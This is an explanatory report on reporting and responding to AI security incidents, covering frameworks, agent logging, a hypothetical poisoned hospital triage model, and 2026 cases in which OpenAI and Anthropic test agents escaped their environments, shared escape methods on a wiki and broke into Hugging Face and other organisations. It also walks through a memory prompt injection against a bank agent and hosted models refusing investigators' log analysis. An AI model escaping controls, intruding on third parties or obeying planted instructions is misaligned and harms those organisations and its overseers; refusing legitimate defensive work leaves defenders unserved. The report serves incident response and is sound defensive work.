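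Suppose an outsider hides an instruction that makes the bank's AI agent try to email a customer's details to a stranger, but the mail server blocks the message. It makes more sense to call this a security incident than a near miss, even though no data left the bank, because an outsider took control of what the agent did. That is a loss of integrity even if the weights and records stay the same, and the next instruction might use a tool that nothing blocks. The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems would probably not apply, since Pustozerova and colleagues note that it depends on harm, not compromise.

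Stealing a model's weights is a security incident as soon as the thief copies them, even if the model keeps working normally. The theft fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident less well, because although the definition covers breaches of intellectual property law, the harm has to come from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. A thief who copies a file from a server has not used the system. The theft is at least a hazard, because the thief can study the copy for weaknesses or remove its safety training.

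The last case is a test agent that enters another company's systems. That company has had a security incident, whether the intruder was a person or a program. For the agent's developer, it is mainly a safety incident because nobody attacked the agent, but it may also be a security incident if the agent broke out of the developer's own controls. Each company has only part of the evidence. The victim can see what the agent touched, while the developer has the agent's instructions and reasoning.

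In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face "primarily as a security issue" and later as a result of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.

### The episode OpenAI treated as a research question

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents used the wiki to share answers to timed web-search tasks and ways of escaping their test environment. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and backup pages appeared. Visitors from OpenAI's network arrived on 21 June, and the editing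 stopped the next day. The public heard about it more than ten weeks later, when Reuters reported what outside researchers had found.

OpenAI explained its silence in a post on 5 September. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, adding that it communicated these matters in research publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany new models. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports two further reasons: the activity did not amount to a security incident, and it resembled behaviour OpenAI had already described.

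This classification has some merit, because anyone can edit DseWiki and the agents did not have to break in. However, they filled the site with material that a moderator then had to remove. If any of them successfully used the escape methods they shared, they also got past OpenAI's security controls.

The classification matters mostly because it affects who hears about the event. A system card is written for people who study or use the model, so it is not a suitable way to tell a wiki's moderators who is flooding their site and how to make it stop. An event can also be reportable even if it falls outside a company's security process. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

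OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment and published a voluntary framework on 16 September. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says the Hugging Face intrusion would have been a complex case, so the cases most likely to affect outsiders have no publication deadline.

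OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties, starting with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise harmed a website. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company now calls unwanted posts like those on the wiki "agent spam" and places them outside traditional security categories.

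### The OECD's reporting framework

Perset and colleagues built the OECD's framework from four sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal of product recalls, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor. These contained 88 possible criteria, from the date of the event to the type of model. The framework keeps 29, of which seven are mandatory. Most were chosen because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, but the OECD added some that it considered essential.

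The framework's main advantage is that almost anyone could use it. A customer who has lost money can describe the harm without access to the bank's logs, and reports from different countries would have the same basic structure.

It is less suited to investigating a cyberattack. None of its four sources specialises in attacks, and Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want more details about causes and remedies from organisations with privileged access. For a security incident, those details should include when the intrusion began, when somebody noticed it, how the attacker got in and which credentials they could have reached. Other organisations also need details they can search for, such as the hash of a malicious file or the version number of an infected package. Early reports will contain gaps and guesses, and should label them.

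### What to record about an agent

A conventional model's mistake may involve only one input and one output, but an agent takes many steps, and an attack can begin long before the harm. Suppose the bank turns its chatbot into an agent that reads attachments, keeps notes between conversations and issues refunds of up to £100 without approval. On 3 March a fraudster sends it a document with hidden text telling it to remember that refunds for failed transfers go to an account the fraudster controls. On 20 March another customer asks for an £80 refund, and the agent sends the money to that account.

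Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements to record about a compromised agent. The table groups most of them under six headings and applies them to this invented case.

| Field | What the bank records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| History of the run | Messages, documents and reasoning from both conversations | The instruction came from an attachment, not from the second customer |
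| Memory reads and writes | The note of 3 March, and each time the agent read it | Which other customers' refunds to check |
| Tools | The tools available, and the exact call to the payment tool | The tool worked properly but received the wrong account number |
| Permissions and autonomy | The £100 limit, and what the agent actually did without approval | No employee saw the payment |
| Delegation | The chain from the customer to the main agent to a refund agent, with the identity each one used | Whose authority the payment relied on |
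| Component versions | Versions of the model, document reader and payment tool | Who else may have the same weakness |

Without the memory records, the bank might blame the payment tool or suspect the second customer. It could also replace the model but leave the fraudster's note in place.

Several of the 17 elements come in pairs, one describing the system's design and the other what happened in the incident. The two can differ. An agent may have access to 20 tools but use only two, or be required to ask for approval but find a way around it. A system can also fail because of how its parts interact, even when each works as intended. A report that names one faulty component would miss this, so Pustozerova and colleagues also ask for the messages between agents.

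The bank has to collect all this before it knows anything is wrong, because the text an agent is working from may disappear when the run ends. EU law requires some logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short when an attacker plants instructions gradually.

The list includes the authentication tokens that the agent used, but including a working token in a report would give every reader a usable credential. An identifier for the token would serve the same purpose.

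The list rests on expert judgement. Two editors, Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, compared agents with other AI systems and drew on input from 23 experts, who appear to be their co-authors. The experts come from universities and companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, and each contributed within their own field. The paper describes no survey, interviews or vote, so readers cannot tell how many of the 23 support each element. It calls the scheme preliminary and leaves open which elements should be mandatory. A sensible next step would be to fill in the scheme for several real incidents and see which elements investigators use.

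### Where organisations can report voluntarily

In *AI Incidents*, Lee Dixon and Frase (2025) favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Three voluntary collections already exist, and they differ considerably in what they accept and how they check it.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. People review each case before adding it, and the database groups reports of the same event under one incident number. Anyone can read it. It mostly covers safety but includes some security cases. For example, its *OpenAI models* page lists the alleged use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victims' expense, with two reports under a single incident.

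The OECD's monitor is also public, but it collects cases automatically from news stories in popular outlets. When Perset and colleagues wrote, it did not yet accept public submissions, though the OECD planned to allow them. Automatic collection is fast and broad, but it makes mistakes. The monitor has at least three entries on the DseWiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it started in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who counts entries to measure a trend should first remove duplicates and check the dates.

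MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, runs a scheme for organisations to share anonymised details of AI incidents with trusted peers but not with the public. Keeping reports private should make them franker, but outsiders cannot judge how complete the collection is. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the scheme covers AI systems in general and not the specifics of agents.

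None of the three can show how common AI security incidents are. The two public collections depend heavily on incidents becoming known, so if a company quietly replaces a stolen credential, the theft may never appear in either. Pustozerova and colleagues find many academic studies of attacks on AI but relatively few documented cases. They attribute this partly to attackers' preference for cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen credentials. Under-reporting could also explain some of the gap.

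### Whether detailed reports help attackers

A full record of the refund fraud would contain customers' messages, the layout of the bank's payment system and a working method of attack, so companies have good reason to worry about who might read such a record.

The experts who advised Pustozerova and Grosse saw other risks. An attacker could break into a company just to trigger a report that reveals the company's secrets. A compromised agent could alter its own logs, and someone who knows which fields a report contains could design an attack that leaves no trace in them. If companies use agents to write or analyse reports, hidden instructions in the evidence could take over those agents.

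Publishing only totals would only partly hide who had an incident. Suppose a regulator announces that banks reported four incidents in a month, and a dishonest competitor filed three of them under false names. The competitor then knows that exactly one was real. If the regulator also breaks down the total by type of system, the competitor might work out whose it was.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying a report's level of detail according to whether it is for publication, for reproducing the incident or for a court. They also recommend replacing free text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many incidents. Such categories make sense for public statistics but would work badly for investigators, because ticked boxes would not show that a note from 3 March caused a payment on 20 March.

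The bank could publish a short summary, send technical warning signs to other banks and keep the full record for investigators. It should store the logs where the agent cannot change them, and could give the regulator a hash of the record straight away. The hash would not reveal the contents, but the regulator could later use it to check that nobody had edited the record.

Fear of punishment may discourage reports as much as fear of leaks. European aviation addresses this by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with rules that remove names from reports and protect people who report honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues think a similar approach could support reporting under the AI Act. Anonymity will be harder to preserve in AI because only a few companies make the leading models, so a description of the model may identify its developer.

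## How to respond when a model, dataset or agent is compromised

The records an organisation needs for a useful incident report also help it stop the damage and repair its system. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-61 revision 3, sets out NIST's general approach to this work. It covers a cycle of preparing, detecting the incident, containing it, removing the cause, recovering and learning. NIST used to treat learning as the last step, but the new revision recommends sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months.

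Revision 3 contains few detailed instructions because methods change too quickly for a fixed document. Three texts add detail about AI: the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) and CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). CISA's playbook is mainly about sharing information. A company can voluntarily report an incident through an encrypted web form, and CISA then assesses and analyses the report and adds other information. All four texts predate the incidents of 2026.

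### Preparing logs and deciding who can switch a model off

Investigators often can't reproduce an AI system's output later, so the system has to log it when it is produced. For each request, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the time, the person or program that made it, the full input and output, the model's version, the documents it retrieved and the tools it called. A session number should link these entries across systems. Response times and the amount of text processed are also worth logging, because unusual values can reveal someone trying to copy a model by sending it a large number of queries.

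Such logs will contain private details about customers or patients, so the organisation has to decide who can read them and how long to keep them, preferably when it designs the system.

The organisation also needs to decide who may switch a model off, and the guides suggest different people. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for the decision, has an engineer carry it out and includes the legal team among those to consult. OWASP has a "model governance lead" decide whether to roll back or shut down the model. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may have the final say on shutting down critical services.

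It seems best to let whoever is on duty switch the model off without a meeting, and to require senior approval to switch it back on. OWASP gives an example target of under 15 minutes for starting to contain a critical incident, which leaves little time to reach a lawyer at night. Switching the model off only works if the organisation has already planned how people will do the model's tasks in the meantime.

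### Detecting a compromise

Ordinary monitoring can detect a stolen credential or an altered file. For a hosted model, OWASP also suggests monitoring its answers to a fixed set of test inputs, since a sudden change may mean the provider has replaced or altered the model. These tests won't reveal a backdoor unless an input happens to contain the trigger.

The warning may therefore come from outside the organisation. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give third parties a way to report possible incidents, and to take those reports seriously. An AI supplier's warning should reach someone who can act on it rather than the sales contact who handled the purchase.

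The Coalition for Secure AI provides sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures that security software can partly automate. Its playbook for an attack on an agent's memory covers isolating the session, alerting the security team, examining the planted entries and deleting them. The playbook for poisoned training data covers only scanning a dataset for anomalies and having a person review the results. It includes no steps for what to do if the reviewer confirms the poisoning. The coalition's framework recommends removing poisoned data and returning to a secure version of the model, but organisations would have to write the procedure for this themselves.

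### Containing the damage without destroying evidence

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. An organisation that runs its own model can disconnect the server. For a hosted model, OWASP recommends cutting the connection and replacing the keys that the organisation's software used. A partial shutdown is sometimes enough. For example, an agent without its tools can still answer questions but can't send money.

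Some of these measures destroy evidence. Resetting an agent's memory stops it from following a planted instruction, but also erases the instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises making forensic copies before containment.

| Evidence | What to save | How responders could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files in use, with their hashes | A rollback or automatic update overwrites them |
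| Prompts and outputs | The system's standing instructions, the user's input, the settings and the original output | Routine deletion removes old logs |
| Retrieved documents | The text the model received and a copy of the search index | Someone corrects the document or rebuilds the index |
| Tool calls | Each call, its contents and the result | The tool's own logs expire sooner than the model's |
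| Agent memory | Every entry, with the date and source | Someone resets the memory to contain the attack |

If an agent is sending out customers' data, responders should cut off its tools immediately and then copy its memory. Disabling the tools leaves the memory intact, so responders can usually stop the harm without losing evidence.

OWASP recommends keeping the copies in storage that nobody can alter. Nelson and colleagues add that formal chain-of-custody records, which show who has handled each item, may not be necessary for every incident. These records are worth keeping for a tampered dataset, because the buyer, the model provider and the dataset's seller may later disagree about who was at fault.

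### Rolling back, filtering, retraining or withdrawing

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the fastest repair, but the organisation has to choose the right version. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking any backup for signs of compromise before restoring it. A matching hash doesn't rule out compromise, because the developer may have trained that version on poisoned data. Responders need a version trained before the tampering, which may be much older than the last version made before anyone noticed it. An old version can also bring back flaws that later updates fixed.

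Filtering leaves the compromised model running but blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. OWASP treats it as an interim safeguard. It makes most sense when responders know the trigger and can send every input that contains it to a person. A filter for known triggers does not protect against undiscovered ones.

Retraining can produce a clean model, but it takes longer, and the provider usually has to do it. The provider has to start from weights that predate the poisoned data, because further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. It also has to fix the process that let the data in. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that user inputs may become training data, so an attacker's messages from the incident could be used to train the next model.

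Withdrawal is the safest choice when no clean version exists and people or another system can do the work. It is also a sensible temporary measure while responders investigate the other options.

OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. An organisation could meet them by installing a clean older version, but retraining a large model would take far longer. The targets should therefore apply to restoring the service, even if by a manual process, rather than to restoring a particular model.

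With an agent, as in the refund fraud, the part to repair may be its memory, documents or tools instead of its weights.

### Recovering and learning

A restored system needs to be tested and monitored more closely than usual. The organisation must also deal with decisions people made using the compromised model. OWASP recommends reassessing every output from the period of compromise, and suggests using another provider's model to help. This review can take much longer than replacing the model, because outputs may have passed into other systems and some people will already have acted on them.

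The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. It also suggests using material from the incident in later training. The organisation should check that material first, because the attacker's examples could poison its model.

### Example: a hospital network in two countries

Suppose a network of 12 hospitals in Ireland and the United Kingdom buys a model that sorts referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine. The model's provider fine-tuned it on a purchased dataset and runs it on a cloud company's servers. Together, the hospitals receive 500 letters a day. All the names, numbers and times in this example are invented.

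At 08:00 on a Tuesday in September, the provider calls the network's security team. The dataset's seller has discovered that in February an intruder changed 400 labels from "urgent" to "routine" on letters that mentioned a certain blood-thinning drug. The provider trained version 4 of the model on this dataset, and the hospitals have used that version for 150 days.

| Time | Model provider | Host | Hospital network |
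|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–09:00 | Warns all affected customers and stops deleting logs | Copies the running servers and their logs | Stops using the model in both countries and starts sorting letters by hand |
| 09:00–12:00 | Sends the dates version 4 was in use and a description of the altered labels | Supplies records of who accessed the model files | Finds every system that used the model's categories and pauses automatic bookings |
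| 12:00–18:00 | Checks which other versions used the dataset | Prepares an isolated server for testing | Finds waiting patients whose letters mention the drug, and has clinicians read those letters first |
| 18:00–08:00 | Traces the training data for version 3 | Installs version 3 on the isolated server | Tests version 3 on past letters that clinicians have already sorted |
| Wednesday onwards | Starts retraining from clean weights and data | Keeps the evidence | Reads the remaining letters and compares version 3 with clinicians' decisions |

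**Serving patients.** Sorting a letter by hand takes a clinician about two minutes, so 500 letters a day take roughly 17 hours of work across the 12 hospitals. This is inconvenient but manageable, so the network can keep the model off while it investigates. Appointments continue, and anyone who contacts a hospital with worsening symptoms gets a new assessment, whatever category the model gave them.

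The model's past decisions are a bigger problem. In 150 days it sorted 75,000 letters and marked 60,000 as routine. About 45,000 of the patients marked routine have since seen a clinician, but 15,000 are still waiting. Reading all 15,000 of their letters would take 500 hours, or ten hours for each of 50 clinicians. Only 900 of the letters mention the drug, and reading those would take each clinician about 36 minutes. The clinicians should still read the rest, because the seller may not have found every alteration. The network then checks whether delays harmed any of the patients already seen.

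The hospitals need the provider to tell them exactly when version 4 was running and which category it gave each letter. The provider needs the categories clinicians corrected so it can test a replacement. It also needs the host's untouched copies, which can show whether anyone altered the model after training.

The host's contract is with the provider, not the hospitals, so it will probably want the provider's permission before it gives the hospitals any records. The provider should arrange this permission in advance, or legal correspondence could take up the first few hours.

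The provider could also switch version 4 off for everyone as soon as it hears about the tampering. This would stop further errors, but letters would pile up at hospitals whose staff didn't know they had to sort them. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define a service provider's authority to act for its customer. Here, the contract could let the provider shut the model down only after reaching the hospitals' emergency contact or trying for 15 minutes.

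One incident lead needs authority over both the Irish and the British hospitals. Otherwise, the Irish hospitals might stop using the model while the British ones wait for their own management to decide. Each country's team can examine its own patients' letters and share only hashes, version numbers and totals with the other. This avoids sending thousands of medical records abroad during an emergency. Meanwhile, lawyers in each country work out which authorities to notify.

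Version 3 is a good candidate for a rollback if the provider can show that it never used the altered data. For the first two weeks, version 3 sorts each letter, but clinicians make the decision without seeing its answer. If its answers compare well with the clinicians' decisions, the hospitals can start using version 3 again while they wait for version 5. If the provider can't trace version 3's data, the hospitals should keep sorting letters by hand.

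### Why the investigation is difficult

In the hospital example, seven months passed between the tampering and the warning. Logs from the dataset seller's servers may no longer exist, so nobody may learn how the intruder got in. If the seller kept an original copy of the dataset, it can at least compare the labels in the two versions. Otherwise, investigators would have to judge from the letters alone which labels look wrong.

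A model's behaviour is harder to establish when the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose version 4 wrongly marks urgent letters about the drug as routine 30% of the time. An investigator who reruns one of these letters once has a 70% chance of getting the correct answer and could conclude that the model is fine. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so repeated runs are much more informative. Investigators should also run the same letters through a clean version for comparison, because uncompromised models make mistakes too.

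Rerunning the model many times shows how it tends to behave, but not what it answered for a particular patient in April. Investigators need the original output to establish that, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI considers it essential to preserve. They also need the model version and settings from that day to make the reruns a fair test.

The provider holds the detailed logs, so unless the contract gives the hospitals access, they have to rely on an account from a company that may be liable for the harm.

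AI tools can help investigators search large logs, but a hosted model may refuse to analyse material from an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that attackers may target AI forensic tools, and it recommends considering isolated environments for these tools.

### How prepared organisations are

There is little good evidence about how well organisations would handle such an incident. OWASP cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. The figure covers security work in general, so it doesn't measure how many have a response plan or have tested one. It is also more than a year old, and AI use has grown a lot since.

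CISA has run two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. Companies, US government agencies and international participants took part, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first exercise lasted four hours and simulated an incident in an AI-enabled system, according to CISA's announcement. The exercises were meant to improve information sharing and help write the playbook, not to score the participants, so they are weak evidence of how quickly any of those organisations could contain a real attack.

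Real incidents are more informative, but most published accounts come from technology companies with capable security teams. Even Grafana Labs missed one credential when it replaced those exposed to the TanStack malware. A hospital with a small IT department would probably find the work harder.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, along with technical drills that measure response times. The hospital network could time how long staff take to switch the model off, reach the provider at night and list the patients whose letters it sorted last month. It should run one of these drills with the model switched off, because a tabletop exercise won't show whether staff can still sort letters by hand.

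### What remains undeveloped

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. Response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Sharing information about incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Participants seem to have seen playbooks as inexpensive but unable to solve the largest problems.

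The panel was small, and the paper discloses that some of the researchers have a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services. Still, the ranking is consistent with the gaps in the existing guides. Gekker and colleagues call for coordinated playbooks suited to AI supply chains, and the sample playbook for poisoned data has no instructions for the model's provider, host or customers.

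Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, that researchers often assume they can inspect a model and test it offline. But operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, have to keep services running with models that their vendors control, and they have little time for testing. The hospitals in the example couldn't run a backdoor scanner that needs the model's weights.

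The review also describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe action after an attacker tampers with a source it uses. The response suffers partly because it is unclear how responsibility is divided between the vendor and the operator. Thapa and colleagues propose judging defences partly by the time from detection to containment, which few tests of a model in isolation would measure.

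They also recommend limiting what an AI system can do and keeping a way to return to an earlier state. This is probably the most useful precaution for an operator that can't inspect its model. If the hospitals' model had only been able to suggest a category, and a clinician had glanced at every letter it marked routine, the tampering would have delayed far fewer patients. These checks would take some of the time the model was meant to save, so the network might check only letters about conditions where a delay is most dangerous.

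## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could see an intruder but did not know who was running it, while OpenAI had records of what its agents had done but did not know they had broken into another company. Both companies have since published accounts detailed enough to measure how long each step of the response took.

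### OpenAI's early warnings

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This decision is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things. But the responders had seen the agents misuse a shared software service, which was a good reason to stop.

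The second alert came on Sunday 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled that service. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported a vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software, and on 7 July it resumed its hacking tests.

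These repairs to the service were sensible, but they did not address the agents' persistence in looking for ways out. One OpenAI team had already seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the agents' unauthorised communication with one another was. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

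### From the intrusion to the public notices

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first theft. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security tools detected signs of the attack as it happened, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

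Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The bank would have had to replace any token that its servers used to download models.

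OpenAI was one of those users. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. (OpenAI's talk at a security conference in August put this on 16 July, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.)

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its research network. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Both companies now realised they were probably investigating the same intrusion.

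| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | First alert at OpenAI, which lets the test continue | – |
| 5 July | Second alert, and OpenAI takes the affected service offline | 8 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 2 |
| 11 July | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 4 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
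| 17 July | OpenAI inquires as a customer | 1 |
| 19 July | Third alert at OpenAI, which starts stopping the tests | 2 |
| 20 July | The companies match the credentials | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 1 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 6 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | 30 |

OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem but fairly quick to disclose it. Its first alert came 14 days before the agents reached Hugging Face's data. Stopping the tests then, or keeping them off after 5 July, would probably have prevented the intrusion. The third alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI then took a day to find the connection and another day to announce it.

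The companies might have found the connection three days earlier if they had compared technical evidence on 17 July. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the OpenAI server name by then. A customer's routine question about its own data would not have given either side much reason to check. Hugging Face's public notice contained no server or account names for other companies to search for in their logs.

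OpenAI's first notice also left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for more details. After Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Forlini, 2026). The full report came 36 days after the first notice. A careful investigation can easily take that long, but OpenAI's staff had handled both alerts, so the company could probably have mentioned them much sooner.

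### What the agents reached

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its summary, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Nearly 7,700 of them took place on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. These figures reflect the investigators' workload more than the harm, because most of the actions failed.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to contain challenges and solutions from hacking tests. They also read some search query records. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or software packages that other organisations download, so the bank's copy of its model would have been safe to keep using.

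The agents got much further into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging. They also proposed a change to one private repository, but it was never included in a release. The agents had permission to alter some of Hugging Face's code, but noze reports that the company's published packages and software images still matched their expected hashes.

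### JFrog, Modal and an unnamed service

Three other companies became involved in different ways, and each needed to hear something different from OpenAI.

The agents exploited vulnerabilities in JFrog's software, which was running on OpenAI's machines. JFrog needed the technical details to fix the product for all its customers. One release of the software lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026).

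A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left an application open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face later amended its timeline to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The correction was important to Modal because its other customers would otherwise have had reason to fear for their data. The customer with the exposed application needed to know that it was unprotected.

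OpenAI calls the third company "Organization 1". The agents found a leaked credential for one of its users' accounts and stored files in that account. OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond the account.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used four accounts on four services during the incident, two of them only to read data. It promised to notify the services' owners. Those owners may have to warn the account holders themselves, since OpenAI may have no other way to reach them.

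### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack because reading more than 17,000 log entries by hand would have taken days. It first tried hosted models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

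Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. The analysis then took hours. Running the model on its own servers also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

The model helped Hugging Face work out which secrets the agents had taken. The agents had disguised much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered, according to noze. Relying on that search might have left many stolen credentials in use. Grafana Labs had serious problems after missing just one.

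Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. This is good advice for a technology company or a large bank, but a small hospital network is unlikely to own suitable hardware. It would do better to check that its outside security firm has such a model ready.

Another solution is for providers to give approved defenders special access to their hosted models. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, and had admitted Hugging Face by 21 July. Hugging Face carried out its first analysis before it had this access.

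The case for special access is that filters hold back defenders more than attackers. A criminal can run an open model without filters, but an investigator using a hosted model has to follow the provider's rules. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants AI available to "every defender, everywhere".

The case against is that criminals can pose as defenders or steal an approved account, and stolen access to AI models is already widely traded. The safeguards also help prevent attacks by AI agents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned some of them off for the tests that led to their agents' intrusions. In OpenAI's later experiments, its usual ChatGPT setup made a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside its task. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

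A provider could reduce the risk by approving organisations in advance and letting them use the model only to read and explain evidence. A model that cannot run commands or connect to other systems is much less useful for carrying out an attack. It could still explain to a criminal how somebody else's attack worked, so the provider would need to keep records of its use. Defenders should also have their own model as a backup, because approval may not arrive in time.

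### Anthropic's test intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and had found three intrusions by 24 July. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

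Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Neither company had noticed. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

In another case, the model published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

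A waiting period could not have protected the scanner, because it is designed to open new packages first. Firms that run such scanners should therefore isolate them from any useful credentials.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and disclosed them publicly on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face had already contained its intruder when OpenAI contacted it, but these two organisations had done nothing to protect themselves. Anthropic's three-day wait was therefore more worrying than OpenAI's one-day delay before telling the public.

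The earliest of the three incidents occurred in April. A letter published by US Rep. Casar's office says that it went undetected for about three months and that there is no indication Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth intrusion that its first search had missed. The intrusion dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The first search had relied on an AI agent and had overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

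Suppliers of test environments can evidently cause as much trouble as software suppliers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic plans new rules for outside testers, so its supplier contracts will probably change too.

### What the outside review added

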